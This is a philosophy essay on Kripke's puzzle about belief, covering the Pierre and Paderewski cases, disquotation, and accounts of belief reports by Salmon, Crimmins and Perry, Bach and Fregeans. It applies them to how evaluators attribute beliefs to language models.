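4. Pierre is also a normal speaker of English who, on reflection, sincerely assents to "London is not pretty".
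5. By the English version of disquotation, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.
6. So Pierre believes that London is pretty, and he believes that London is not pretty.

Line 6 is surprising, but it is not a contradiction, because people can have contradictory beliefs. The strengthened form of disquotation does produce a contradiction. Pierre is not reticent, and he has no inclination to assent to "London is pretty", so:

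7. Pierre does not believe that London is pretty.

Line 7 contradicts line 3, so the person describing Pierre has contradicted herself. This would happen even if Pierre had no opinion in English. Suppose he and his neighbours think they have seen too little of the city to judge it. He would still not assent to "London is pretty", so line 7 would still follow.

The derivation never replaces one English name with another. In *The Prince and the Phone Booth* (1989), Mark Crimmins and John Perry call Pierre's case the most famous puzzle of its kind and point out that it has nothing to do with substitution.

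### Four ways to describe Pierre

Once Pierre lives in London, we can base our reports on his French, his English, both or neither. Kripke finds all four options unacceptable.

If we disregard Pierre's French, we must say either that he never believed that London is pretty or that he has stopped believing it. Before he moved, Pierre was just like Marie, who speaks only French and firmly says "Londres est jolie". If Pierre's later life could show that he never had the belief, we could not credit Marie with it either until we knew whether she would move to London and learn English. Saying that he has stopped believing it is no better, because he still repeats everything he ever said in French and insists that he hasn't changed his mind, and nothing in his French gives us a reason to doubt him.

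If we disregard Pierre's English instead, we treat him differently from his neighbours, who use the same words with the same knowledge of the city. Kripke imagines an electric shock that wipes out Pierre's French and all his memories of France. Pierre would then be like his neighbours, and we would have to say that he believes that London is not pretty. But destroying memories can't give someone a new belief, so he must have had this one before the shock. Disregarding both languages has the problems of both earlier options.

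The remaining option is to accept both assents and conclude that Pierre has contradictory beliefs. Kripke replies that Pierre could be a leading logician who would never tolerate a contradiction he noticed. In Kripke's words, Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen." He doesn't know that Londres is London, so logic alone can't show him that one of his beliefs is false.

Salmon defends this last option, arguing that Pierre does have contradictory beliefs and that his circumstances completely excuse him. To show this, Salmon defines the terms in the disquotational principle. A normal speaker takes each ordinary sentence to express the proposition it does express, and an assent is sincere if the speaker gives it because she believes the proposition she takes the sentence to express. With these definitions, the simple principle is true by logic alone, and line 6 follows from the story.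 The strengthened principle does not follow from the definitions, and Salmon rejects it. Pierre can believe what "London is pretty" expresses and still withhold assent from those words, because he doesn't recognise that he believes it.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that "Londres est jolie" and "London is pretty" express one definite proposition, and Kripke doubts that we can assume this in Pierre's case. Salmon acknowledges that someone with this doubt might refuse to call Pierre a normal speaker of French, as Salmon defines the term. He finds that very implausible, since Pierre speaks French as well as anyone in France.

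Describing Pierre in different terms does not settle whether he believes that London is pretty. We can say that he believes that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and that the city he calls "London" is not, and that he doesn't realise they are the same. Kripke agrees with this description and accepts that it may contain every relevant fact, but it still doesn't answer the original question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about modes of presentation. Pierre clearly has two ways of thinking of London, but we still need to know which belief reports are true of someone who thinks of one city in two ways. Similarly, an evaluator may have a transcript of a model's answers that leaves out nothing relevant and still have to decide what to write after "the model believes that".

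### Inferences and descriptions

The puzzle does not depend on contradictory beliefs. Suppose that Pierre had been more cautious in France and said only "Si New York est jolie, Londres est jolie aussi". By the usual principles, he now has two beliefs:

- If New York is pretty, London is pretty.
- London is not pretty.

It follows by *modus tollens* (the rule that "if p then q" and "not q" together imply "not p") that New York is not pretty. These two beliefs are consistent, and the inference is elementary. But Pierre can't make it, however good his logic is, because for all he knows, Londres and London are different cities. If he drew the conclusion anyway, he would commit a fallacy. He may even suspect that New York is pretty and take this as a reason to think the two names refer to different cities.

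This variant matters for any account, such as Schwitzgebel's, on which belief depends partly on inference. A model in Pierre's position would fail to draw an obvious conclusion from the beliefs we attribute to it. An evaluator who relied on those attributions would conclude that the model reasons badly, when it reasons correctly but lacks one piece of information.

A follower of Frege might explain the case by saying that Pierre associates different descriptions with the two names, as he does in the original story, where he heard attractive things about Londres and saw unattractive parts of London. But Kripke shows that the puzzle arises even when the descriptions are the same. Pierre may learn in France that "Platon" is the name of a major Greek philosopher, and later learn in England that "Plato" is too. He can still suppose that these were two philosophers with similar names and that only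 one of them was bald.

A more precise description doesn't solve the puzzle either. Suppose that Pierre has never been to England and identifies London only as the capital of England and the site of Buckingham Palace, where the Queen lives. He learned the same facts in French about Londres, the capital of "Angleterre" and the site of the "palais de Buckingham". He believes in each language that only one city fits the description. He can still believe that London and Londres are different cities by supposing that England and Angleterre are different countries, each with its own queen and palace.

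We could replace "England" with a description too, but any name in that description would raise the same problem. To stop the regress, we would need descriptions that contain no names or similar words and still fit only London. Kripke sees no convincing reason to think such descriptions exist. This is strong evidence against explaining Pierre's two ways of thinking of London by descriptions in ordinary words. The two ways may still differ in some other respect, such as how he acquired them.

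McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, argues that the puzzle is not specifically about belief or names. He also notes that Pierre could have formed his two opinions from the same kind of source, such as two books about London, one in French and one in English. This version is closer to the situation of a language model that has learned about cities only from text.

### One name in one language

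Refusing to translate names would block the puzzle in Pierre's case, but the puzzle can also arise with a single name in a single language. Without translation, we could report only that Pierre believes that Londres is pretty, which does not conflict with his belief that London is not. Kripke considers this refusal desperate. French students learn "London" as the English for "Londres", and if names could not be translated, nobody could properly report in English what French speakers believe about Plato, England or London.

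Peter learns that "Paderewski" is the name of a famous pianist, and he assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later, he hears different people speak of a Polish nationalist leader and prime minister called Paderewski. He doubts that politicians can be musical, so he concludes that two men shared the name and assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent", meaning the politician. In fact, the pianist and the politician were the same man. By the English version of disquotation, without any translation, Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent and believes that Paderewski had no musical talent.

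One reply is that "Paderewski" is ambiguous for Peter, so we can't simply repeat his sentences when we report his beliefs. Kripke answers that before Peter heard of the politician, he used the name like anyone else who knew only of the pianist, and we would report his beliefs the same way as theirs. The same is true of his later use if we ignore the earlier one. Asking whether Peter's personal version of English translates word for word into ours, or whether he meets the conditions for disquotation, restates the same problem in Kripke's view.

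The Paderewski case is especially relevant to scoring procedures that match sentences. In Pierre's case, an evaluator could notice that he used two different names. Peter's answers contain the same name, so an evaluator who compared them would see a contradiction. To find out why, she would need to know which conversation each answer came from, or ask him how many people called Paderewski he had heard of.

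### Rabbits, beeches and doctors

Kripke extends the puzzle from names to words for natural kinds, such as species. Pierre is not a zoologist, and he learns each country's word from the rabbits people show him there. As far as he knows, "lapin" and "rabbit" may refer to two similar species that only an expert could tell apart. The same is true of "hêtre" and "beech". The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell a beech from an elm, although he used both words with their normal meanings. Pierre may wonder whether the trees he knew in France as "hêtres" were beeches or elms, and still count as a normal speaker of French.

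Kripke does not extend the puzzle to every word. He thinks that Pierre, if he reflects enough, must conclude that "médecin" and "doctor" apply to the same people, and that "heureux" and "happy" also match. A plausible reason is that anyone who knows what doctors do can work out who counts as one, while membership of a species depends on facts that ordinary speakers may not know. Kripke is unsure exactly which words are exempt. In a note, he imagines a Pierre who believes that the air in England and France affects the body differently, so that things that feel hot in one country feel cold in the other. This Pierre might assent to both "C'est chaud" and "This is cold" about the same object, and Kripke then wonders whether he was right about doctors.

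The puzzle can also arise within a single language for words that name kinds. "Furze" and "gorse" name the same shrub, but someone who learned the words separately might assent to a sentence about furze and withhold assent from the same sentence about gorse. By contrast, according to Kripke, someone who assents to "Jones is a doctor" but not to "Jones is a physician" either misunderstands one of the words or could correct himself on reflection, so disquotation does not apply to him until he has done so.

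Since we often use kind terms to make general claims, the puzzle affects beliefs that are not about any particular individual. Suppose that in France Pierre meets only wild rabbits, which run away from him, and he assents to "Les lapins sont craintifs". In England he meets only pet rabbits, which climb into his lap. He takes them for a different species and assents to "Rabbits are not shy". It follows by disquotation and translation that he believes that rabbits are shy, and by disquotation alone that he believes that rabbits are not shy.

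"Rabbits are shy" is a generic, so it can be true even if some rabbits are bold. But we can't make Pierre's beliefs consistent by saying that he thinks rabbits are shy in general and regards the English pets as exceptions. He doesn't think the pets are lapins, so he doesn't regard them as exceptions to what he believes about lapins. When he says "Rabbits are not shy", he is rejecting the general claim about the species in front of him. The explanation would fit someone who knew that all these animals were rabbits and had noticed that tame ones behave differently.

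A claim with "all" makes the problem clearer because it allows no exceptions. Suppose that Pierre reads in French that all beeches, wherever they grow, are protected, and believes it. In England a neighbour points to a tree and tells him that it is a beech, and he believes that too. We would report his beliefs as follows:

- All beeches are protected.
- This tree is a beech.

Together they imply that the tree is protected, but Pierre can't draw this conclusion, because he doesn't know that beeches are hêtres. He might cut the tree down without thinking he was breaking any rule. Someone who had only the two reports would expect him to leave it alone, and might accuse him of dishonesty if he later said he didn't know the tree was protected.

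### An argument that that-clauses are too coarse

Kripke mainly draws the modest conclusion that the puzzle is real and that any theory of belief must deal with it, just as any theory of truth must deal with the liar paradox (the problem raised by the sentence "This sentence is false"). He also says that these cases strain our practice of attributing beliefs, "perhaps to the point of breakdown", and that they strain the notion of the content of an assertion. In a note he adds that he may be "more assertive elsewhere".

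Kripke goes a little further in the preface to the 1980 edition of *Naming and Necessity*, where he writes, in a passage Salmon quotes, that he is "unsure that the apparatus of 'propositions' does not break down in this area". This is a doubt about propositions in general. It differs from the claim that that-clauses fail to distinguish propositions finely enough, which assumes that there are finer propositions to distinguish. If the apparatus does break down, dividing propositions more finely might not repair it.

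Kripke's readers have drawn other lessons from the puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him as blaming the puzzle on our practice of reporting beliefs. Salmon thinks Kripke favours the view that the problematic reports about Pierre are neither true nor false. Frances, in *Saul Kripke*, suggests that the main lesson is to trust our intuitions about meaning less, though he notes that Kripke never explicitly says so.

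The stronger conclusion therefore needs an argument of its own. That-clauses are too coarse if the same clause, with the same meaning, can report beliefs with different contents. The Paderewski case provides the simplest version of the argument because it does not involve translation:

1. Peter is a normal speaker of English who, on reflection, sincerely assents to "Paderewski had musical talent" and to "Paderewski had no musical talent".
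2. If a normal speaker of English sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection, she believes what we report by putting that sentence after "believes that".
3. So Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent, and he believes that Paderewski had no musical talent.
4. If each that-clause picks out exactly one proposition, Peter believes a proposition and its negation.
5. Anyone who believes a proposition and its negation can discover by logic alone that one of these beliefs is false.
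6. Peter can't discover by logic alone that one of his beliefs is false.
7. So it is not the case that each that-clause picks out exactly one proposition.

Premises 1 and 6 are part of Kripke's story, or follow from it as they do for Pierre. Premise 2 is the simple disquotational principle. Kripke says it appears self-evident, but he concludes that we are in no position to apply it to cases like this one, so he does not assert line 3. Premise 4 applies the standard view of that-clauses. Kripke relies on something like premise 5 when he argues that anyone can, in principle, notice and correct contradictory beliefs. He does not draw the conclusion in line 7, which supports philosophers who individuate contents by types of cognitive act. They can say that Peter thinks of Paderewski in two types of act, which the that-clause doesn't distinguish.

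The argument is valid, and premise 5 is its most doubtful step. Frances discusses a related principle he calls Consistency, according to which someone who believes both p and not-p is irrational. He notes that Kripke never stated it, although most philosophers think the puzzle depends on it. Frances argues that Consistency and disquotation can't both be true, and reports that many opponents of Frege give up Consistency.

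Frances imagines that the philosopher Aristotle found the secret of eternal life and reappeared in the twentieth century as the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. A reader who didn't know this might believe that Aristotle was a philosophical genius and also, when gossiping about the magnate, that Aristotle was not a philosophical genius. Frances suggests that these beliefs would contradict each other, even though the reader was rational and could not discover the conflict by thinking. If he is right, we can understand two sentences without being able to tell that one is the negation of the other.

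The example makes it plausible to reject premise 5, but it doesn't settle the question. A defender of finer contents would say that the reader has two contents about one man, which can't both be true although neither is the negation of the other. Which description is better depends on what contents are for. One proposition about Paderewski is enough to specify what the world must be like for Peter's belief to be true, but not to explain which conclusions he draws and what surprises him. An evaluator can therefore use coarse contents to mark a model's beliefs as true or false, but needs finer ones to check whether those beliefs are consistent.

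Both sides have reason to reject the strengthened disquotational principle. On Salmon's view, Pierre can believe a proposition without recognising it in some of the words that express it. On the finer view, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" may be true because he accepts one of several contents that the clause covers, even if he withholds assent from another. Salmon also shows that, given the story and the principle of translation, the strengthened disquotational principle for English and the simple disquotational principle for French can't both hold in every case. Failing to assent to a sentence is therefore poor evidence that someone lacks the belief it is meant to report, and this conclusion is better supported than any particular account of propositions.

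### Disquotation for language models

Evaluators who report that a model believes what it says are using disquotation, so the model's answer should meet the same qualifications that Kripke places on a person's assent. Some of these qualifications are harder to apply to models than to people.

Capable models seem to count as normal speakers if the criteria concern only how they use words. They use "London" and "pretty" in the usual combinations, answer ordinary questions about the city and correct common mistakes. Salmon's definition also requires a normal speaker to take a sentence to express the proposition it actually expresses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that a model does this, so on their view disquotation doesn't apply to models.

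For people, reflection usually means pausing to consider what a sentence means. Salmon requires only that the speaker think about the sentence enough to interpret it as she normally would. A one-word "yes" gives little evidence that a model has done this, so an evaluator might let the model reason in writing before it answers, and then ask it to check the answer. In Schwitzgebel's periodic table example, disquotation would apply only to the answer the model gave after listing the elements. But Smolin and Wilder found that reflection can lead to different answers on different occasions, so the model might answer differently if it reflected again.

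Sincerity is the hardest qualification to establish. We usually assume that people are sincere unless we have reason to doubt it, such as knowing that they are on stage. A model may be playing a role set by its instructions or the earlier conversation, or giving the answer it predicts the user wants. On Salmon's definition, an assent is sincere only if the speaker gives it because she believes what she takes the sentence to express. This definition makes the disquotational principle safe, but an evaluator can't use the principle to discover a model's beliefs, because she would need to know what the model believes before she could tell whether its answer was sincere.

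This is a particular problem for honesty evaluations. If an evaluator infers a model's belief from its statement by disquotation, and then checks whether the statement matches that belief, the model will always pass. The evaluator needs evidence of the belief other than the statement.

The requirement that circumstances be normal also needs a new interpretation for models. Salmon excludes hypnosis, drugs and an evil demon who controls the speaker. A researcher who alters a model's activations while it answers resembles the demon, and it is at least doubtful that circumstances are normal when a prompt is designed to force a particular answer. If a long conversation has changed the model's answers, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the principle is useful because it includes a time and context, which limit the report to what the model believes in that conversation.

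The strengthened principle is even less reliable for models than for people. A model trained to avoid giving opinions may reply that beauty is subjective when someone asks whether London is pretty. This resembles reticence, so an evaluator shouldn't conclude that the model has no belief on the matter. To use its failure to assent as evidence, she would need to show that the model readily reveals beliefs of this kind when it has them.

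A model that assents to both "Londres est jolie" and "London is not pretty" is not necessarily in Pierre's position. It may have sampled an unlikely token, or it may respond differently to questions in French and English. Pierre gives each answer consistently, uses both names normally and doesn't know that they refer to the same city. Capable models can translate "Londres" as "London", so they probably don't have his problem with such a famous city. The problem is more likely to arise with an obscure person or plant that appears under different names in separate documents, when nothing in the training text connects the names. An evaluator can begin by asking the model whether the two names refer to the same thing. If it consistently answers yes but still gives conflicting answers about that thing, ignorance of the identity probably doesn't explain the conflict.

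## Replies to the charge that that-clauses are too coarse

Peter thinks Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician are two different men, and the argument from coarseness uses his conflicting assents to conclude that some that-clauses do not pick out exactly one proposition. Critics have questioned the steps from his assents to reports of his beliefs, from those reports to contradictory beliefs, and from contradictory beliefs to a mistake in logic. They also disagree about what "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" means, and therefore about how much we learn from it.

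### One proposition taken in two ways

In *Illogical Belief*, Salmon (1989) accepts that people in Peter's position have contradictory beliefs, but denies that they would discover the conflict through logic. On his view, the clause "that Paderewski had musical talent" picks out one Russellian proposition, consisting of the man and the property of having musical talent.

Salmon analyses belief using a relation he calls BEL, which holds between a person, a proposition and a way of taking the proposition. BEL(A, p, x) means that A agrees to p when taking it in way x. Salmon says little about what ways of taking are, but he requires that a fully rational person with conflicting attitudes to one proposition must be taking it in different ways. He connects BEL to ordinary belief as follows:

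A believes p if and only if, for some x, A is familiar with p by means of x and BEL(A, p, x).

Peter takes the proposition that Paderewski had musical talent in one way when he thinks of the pianist and in another when he thinks of the politician. He agrees to it when he thinks of the pianist, and agreeing to it in one way is enough for belief, so "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" is true. He agrees to its negation when he thinks of the politician, so "Peter believes that Paderewski had no musical talent" is also true.

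In Salmon's technical sense, Peter also withholds belief from the proposition, because there is at least one way of taking it in which he doesn't agree. He would fail to believe it only if there were no way of taking it in which he agreed. People can withhold belief by disbelieving or by suspending judgement. Salmon's *Being of Two Minds* (1995) defines doubt to cover both, so on his account a person can believe and doubt the same proposition.

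The BEL relation also explains why Salmon rejects the converse of disquotation, the principle that someone who believes that p and isn't reticent will assent to "p". Someone believes a proposition if they agree to it under at least one way of taking it, but a question's wording may present it in another way.

Salmon traces the expectation that logic will help Peter to a general principle about reasoning. The principle says that if a rational person believes p, considers q, realises that q follows trivially from p, and has time to reflect, she will come to believe q unless she has independent reasons against it, in which case she will give up p. Salmon thinks the principle fails in exactly those cases that are like Peter's. Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent, and knows it follows that the claim "Paderewski had no musical talent" is false. But if someone mentions this consequence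 while he is thinking of the politician, he will reject it without reconsidering his opinion of the pianist, and he will have reasoned correctly both times.

Salmon's account conflicts with how people ordinarily report beliefs. In the Superman stories, Lois Lane doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. According to Salmon, she does believe that Clark Kent is Superman, because she agrees to that proposition when someone presents it as "Superman is Superman". She even believes that Superman is not Superman. Salmon gives three reasons why most people would say otherwise:

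- They confuse the claim that Lois doesn't realise that Clark Kent is Superman with the claim that she doesn't realise that the sentence "Clark Kent is Superman" is true.
- They see her reject the sentence and wrongly infer that she doesn't believe the proposition at all.
- They follow an established practice of using the words of a report to convey how the person takes the proposition, although this is not part of what the report means.

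McKinsey's *The Semantics of Belief Ascriptions* (1999) argues that explanations like the last one don't work. In his example, a hotel clerk sees a scruffy philosopher called Larry and tells a security guard to throw him out. Someone who knows Larry remarks, "The desk clerk believes that Larry is a street person." This is true, and nobody takes it to suggest that the clerk would use the name "Larry", which he has never heard. Philosophers call such a report *de re* because it identifies whom the belief is about but leaves open how the believer thinks of him. On Salmon's account, all reports containing names are *de re*. McKinsey objects that competent speakers would then constantly be trying to give these reports a meaning they can't have.

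Salmon can partly answer this, because he claims that the practice applies only to people who have conflicting attitudes to one proposition and mistake it for two. The clerk isn't such a person, but Lois is. McKinsey quotes an example from Jonathan Berg in which a viewer who admires Superman's disguise remarks that even clever Lois Lane believes that Superman is a reporter. The remark seems true and doesn't suggest that Lois would put it that way.

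The Paderewski case raises a similar problem. Salmon notes that a sentence usually presents its proposition to a given person in exactly one way, but sometimes in more than one. "Paderewski had musical talent" presents its proposition to Peter in two ways, so the words can't convey which one he agrees to. Listeners have to infer this from whether the conversation is about concerts or politics.

### Reports about notions

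*The Prince and the Phone Booth* argues that whether a belief report is true depends partly on the conversation in which it is made. Crimmins and Perry treat a belief as a particular thing in someone's mind, which starts at some time and has causes and effects. Its parts include ideas of properties and notions of individuals. People can have similar notions but never share one. Peter has two notions of Paderewski, one from learning about him as a pianist and one from hearing about him as a politician. As long as Peter doesn't connect them, he can have opposite beliefs about Paderewski without internal inconsistency.

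On this account, a report claims that someone has a belief with a certain content and that the belief involves a certain notion. No word in the report stands for the notion, so Crimmins and Perry call it an unarticulated constituent of the claim. They compare "it's raining", which is always about some place even when the speaker doesn't name one. On the phone to a friend in Kansas City, it may be about Kansas City. Leaving out the time, "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" means:

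∃b [B(Peter, b) ∧ Content(b) = p ∧ Responsible(n, r, b)]

In words, Peter has a belief b whose content p is that Paderewski had musical talent, and the notion n is why Paderewski occupies place r in that content. The symbol ∃ means that any belief meeting these conditions makes the report true, but the conversation determines which notion n is. The same sentence is therefore true when people are discussing concerts, because n is then Peter's notion of the pianist, and false when they are discussing politics, because n is then his notion of the politician.

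Crimmins and Perry reject disquotation as a general principle because it assumes that "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" is true or false by itself, while on their view only particular uses of it are. But rejecting disquotation isn't enough to defeat the argument from coarseness. Both reports about Peter are true when used in the right conversations, and each implies that he has a belief with the content its that-clause expresses. Crimmins and Perry must therefore agree with Salmon that someone can have contradictory beliefs without being able to discover this by logic.

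An account based on names rather than notions would not handle Peter's case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* discusses the sentence "Giorgione is so-called because of his size". It becomes false if we replace "Giorgione" with "Barbarelli", another name for the same painter, because "so" then refers to a different name. A hidden "so" in belief reports could explain why replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" seems to matter. But Peter's two beliefs involve the same name, so a hidden reference to it wouldn't distinguish them.

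Crimmins and Perry also show that the relevant notion can change while the that-clause stays the same. In an example from Mark Richard, a man sees a woman in a phone booth with a runaway steamroller heading towards her, and waves to warn her. He is also talking to her on the phone, without realising that she is the woman he sees. According to Crimmins and Perry, he would speak falsely if he said into the phone, "I believe you are in danger." But if the woman sees him waving and says that the man watching her believes she is in danger, he can truthfully reply, "The man watching you believes you are in danger," although he is that man. The word "I" draws attention to his notion of the person on the phone, while the description draws attention to the notion that makes him wave.

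Crimmins and Perry accept that this complicates the logic of belief reports. Even the inference from "A believes that S" to "A believes that S" can fail if the conversation changes in between. The meaning of a report also depends on more than the meanings of its words.

A harder problem arises when the relevant notion doesn't exist. Suppose a blind man is facing a distant building, and a passer-by who doesn't know he is blind says, "He believes that that building is far away." The passer-by is trying to talk about a notion the man got from seeing the building, but there isn't one. The account seems to imply that the passer-by has made no claim. Yet if someone replied, "He doesn't believe that," we would think the reply was true.

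Crimmins and Perry answer that the reply is about a condition that a notion might meet, here the condition of being the man's visual notion of the building. The reply is true because he has no notion that meets this condition, and so has no belief involving one. They also use conditions to explain reports by people who can't identify any particular notion. For example, readers of Mark Twain's *The Prince and the Pauper* may know nothing specific about how the nobleman Miles Hendon thinks of Prince Edward, but they can assume that he has the kind of notion that every adult in England had, and report his beliefs accordingly. This answer is plausible, but it makes the meaning of many reports less definite. Crimmins and Perry concede that a report may fall between a claim about a notion and a claim about a condition.

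### Reports that describe beliefs

Salmon, Crimmins and Perry assume that if "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" is true, Peter believes the proposition its that-clause expresses. Kent Bach calls this the Specification Assumption, and he rejects it in *Do Belief Reports Report Beliefs?* (2000). In *A Puzzle about Belief Reports* (2000), he holds that a that-clause merely describes what someone believes. Similarly, "she bought a red car" describes a purchase without specifying which car she bought.

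On Bach's view, the that-clause in "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" expresses one proposition, but Peter's belief may have a more specific content, for example that Paderewski the pianist had musical talent. The report is true if the clause describes this belief well enough for the conversation. "Peter believes that Paderewski had no musical talent" can also be true, because its clause describes a different belief. The two clauses express contradictory propositions, but it doesn't follow that Peter believes either of them. Bach therefore accepts both reports but rejects the inference that Peter has contradictory beliefs.

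Changing the clause to "that Paderewski the pianist had musical talent" wouldn't make the report exact. Suppose Peter hears a poor recording from the end of Paderewski's career and takes the performer for another pianist with the same name. He might assent to "Paderewski the pianist had musical talent" when he thinks of the early concerts and reject it when he thinks of the recording. Adding more detail would still allow confusions of the same kind. This is the point of Bach's claim that every case is potentially a Paderewski case, so we can't rely on any that-clause to give the exact content of a belief, even when the believer isn't confused.

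Bach's reply concedes a good deal to the argument from coarseness. He can maintain that each that-clause picks out exactly one proposition only because he denies that this proposition has to be what the person believes, so his reply doesn't help anyone who wants that-clauses to distinguish beliefs.

Brogaard (2006), in *Beliefs Do Not Report Beliefs (More on the Specification Assumption)*, objects that Bach's view makes some disagreements hard to explain. In her example, Jason says that the confused man, John, believes Paderewski had musical talent, and Delia tells Jason that he is wrong. They seem to disagree, but on Bach's view both could be right, since the that-clause describes John's belief about the pianist but nothing he believes about the statesman.

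Brogaard answers that "believes" stands for different relations in different contexts, depending on the standards for describing beliefs. Some philosophers hold a similar view of "knows", on which a claim to knowledge has to meet a higher standard in some conversations than in others. Brogaard's answer makes the view consistent, but it doesn't explain why Jason and Delia seem to disagree. Since Delia is replying directly to Jason, we would expect the same standard to apply to both of them, in which case one of them is wrong. Crimmins and Perry face the same difficulty, because on their account Jason and Delia could be talking about different notions.

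Brogaard nevertheless finds Bach's view attractive. In *Bach and Chalmers on Belief Reports* (2006), she notes that it treats belief reports as relating a person to a proposition, without adding a mode of presentation as a third item. She interprets David Chalmers similarly. On her reading, "A believes that p" is true if A endorses some proposition suitably coordinated with p. The two propositions must concern the same objects and properties, and A's way of thinking of them must suit the sentence and the reporter's context. Several beliefs could meet these requirements.

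Other evidence against the Specification Assumption doesn't involve confusion about who is who. Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case where Pete doesn't know that Ann is six, but if he did, he would conclude that she could easily learn to play tennis. Someone who knows her age may report that Pete believes that Ann can easily learn to play tennis. The report can seem true even though Pete hasn't drawn that conclusion. Schwarz notes, however, that such reports aren't always true when the that-clause follows from what Pete believes combined with what we know. *Is Belief a Propositional Attitude?* goes further than Bach and argues that in some true reports, neither the that-clause nor the speaker can plausibly be taken to refer to any proposition.

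### Ways of thinking as contents

Followers of Frege keep the Specification Assumption and make the specified contents finer. They usually hold that a name inside a that-clause refers to a way of thinking of its ordinary bearer, often called a sense or concept, rather than to the bearer itself. Pautz (2008), in *An Argument against Fregean That-Clause Semantics*, explains the reasoning. Ralph may believe that Hesperus is Hesperus without believing that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If belief is a relation to the proposition that a that-clause names, these two clauses must name different propositions. If what a clause names also depends on what its parts refer to, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" must refer to different things inside the clauses. They can't both refer to the planet Venus, so they refer to concepts.

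This reasoning doesn't apply directly to Peter, because both reports about him contain the name "Paderewski". A Fregean can say that the name refers to Peter's concept of the pianist in one report and to his concept of the politician in the other. "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" is then true if the name refers to the first concept and false if it refers to the second. When both reports about Peter are true, they don't attribute a proposition and its negation to him. In *Indexical propositions and de re belief ascriptions*, Balaguer (2005) defends a version of the Fregean view that he says solves both this puzzle and the one about London and Londres.

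This solution allows each use of a that-clause to pick out exactly one proposition, but different uses of the same clause can pick out different ones. It therefore comes close to accepting the conclusion of the argument from coarseness. Crimmins and Perry object that we often don't know what sense someone attaches to a name, so on this solution we often wouldn't know what belief we were attributing. Salmon objects that one Fregean treatment of Pierre implies that "Londres est jolie" has its usual literal translation into English, but that a French report of Pierre's belief containing those words does not.

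Pautz's own argument concerns the claim that names in that-clauses refer to concepts. It begins with a report about a place that doesn't exist:

1. Ralph believes that Atlantis is an underwater city.
2. If the Fregean account is right, "Atlantis" in this report refers to the concept of Atlantis.
3. If a name refers to something and contributes nothing else to the truth of a sentence, we can infer that there is something of which the rest of the sentence is true, with the thing named as an example.
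4. So there is something that Ralph believes is an underwater city, namely the concept of Atlantis.

The conclusion is absurd, since Ralph doesn't think any concept is a city. The argument also works for names of real things. "Ralph believes that Hesperus is a planet" implies that there is something Ralph believes is a planet, but that thing is Venus, not a concept.

A Fregean might object that the argument moves the phrase "the concept of Atlantis" into the that-clause, where it would refer to a concept of a concept. Pautz replies that the phrase stays outside the clause, where it keeps its usual reference. Another objection is that the rule in line 3 fails for quotations. "'Four' has four letters" is true, but we can't infer that there is something such that "it" has four letters, because "it" has two. Pautz answers that the quotation marks are part of the name of the word. If we replace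 the whole name, we get "there is something such that it has four letters", which is true.

Pautz thinks Fregeans would do better to reject the inference and explain why it fails by giving claims such as line 4 a special analysis based on ideas from David Kaplan. But he argues that this response faces serious problems too. Without a satisfactory explanation, Fregeans have to give up either a very plausible rule of logic or their account of names in that-clauses.

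The argument doesn't show that the contents of beliefs are coarse. Pautz points out that it doesn't affect accounts on which the truth of a report depends on the believer's concepts but the names in the report don't refer to those concepts. A philosopher could therefore hold that Peter believes two fine-grained propositions about Paderewski and that our that-clauses name neither.

### Which belief, or one of several

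These accounts differ over whether a true report identifies a particular belief or means only that the person has one of several. Suppose a language model is in Peter's position because it learned about Paderewski from concert reviews and political histories, and nothing connected the two. During a conversation about concerts, an evaluator asks whether Paderewski had musical talent. The model answers "yes", and the answer meets all the qualifications on disquotation. The table shows what the evaluator could infer.

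| Account | What a true report conveys | What the evaluator can infer from one "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon | The model agrees to the proposition in at least one way of taking it | The model believes that Paderewski had musical talent, whatever the conversation |
| Crimmins and Perry | The model has a belief with this content that involves the notion under discussion | The report is true in a conversation about concerts |
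| Bach | The model has some belief that the clause describes well enough in this context | The model has a belief of roughly this kind, whose exact content remains open |
| Fregean | The model believes one finely distinguished proposition | The report is true if "Paderewski" in it refers to the model's way of thinking of the pianist |

On Salmon's account, the evaluator can copy the report from the transcript into a summary without making it false, because the report is true if the model agrees with the proposition under at least one way of taking it. For the same reason, the report does little to help her predict what the model will answer when the conversation turns to Polish politics.

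If Crimmins and Perry are right, the report is more useful for prediction, but she has to record the conversation with it and assume that the model has a suitable notion of Paderewski. If the model answered "yes" only because reviews of pianists tend to be favourable, she would be like the passer-by who took a blind man to be looking at a building, and her report would be false or express no claim. On the Fregean account, she needs evidence of how the model thinks of Paderewski before she knows which belief she is reporting. On Bach's account, she can report the belief without settling this, but more careful wording wouldn't make the report exact.

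On all four accounts, if the model later answers "no" to the same question in a conversation about politics, the new answer doesn't show that the earlier report was false, and the two answers together don't show that the model reasons badly. The accounts also imply that we can't work out which conclusions a believer will draw from the words of a that-clause alone. One account explains the missing information by ways of taking a proposition, another by notions, a third by more specific contents and the fourth by concepts. Scott Soames and Peter Hanks instead appeal to the cognitive acts by which people represent things. The Paderewski case is therefore strong evidence that belief reports leave out something important, but much weaker evidence that the missing information is part of the belief's content.

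Ordinary speakers have ways of supplying the missing information, and evaluators could use them too. Crimmins and Perry mention saying how the person would put the belief, what evidence led to it, or what the person is likely to do because of it. An evaluator could write that the model, when discussing Paderewski's concerts, believes that Paderewski had musical talent, and include the question and the preceding text. If she doesn't know which notion is involved, she can report the model's answer without attributing a belief.

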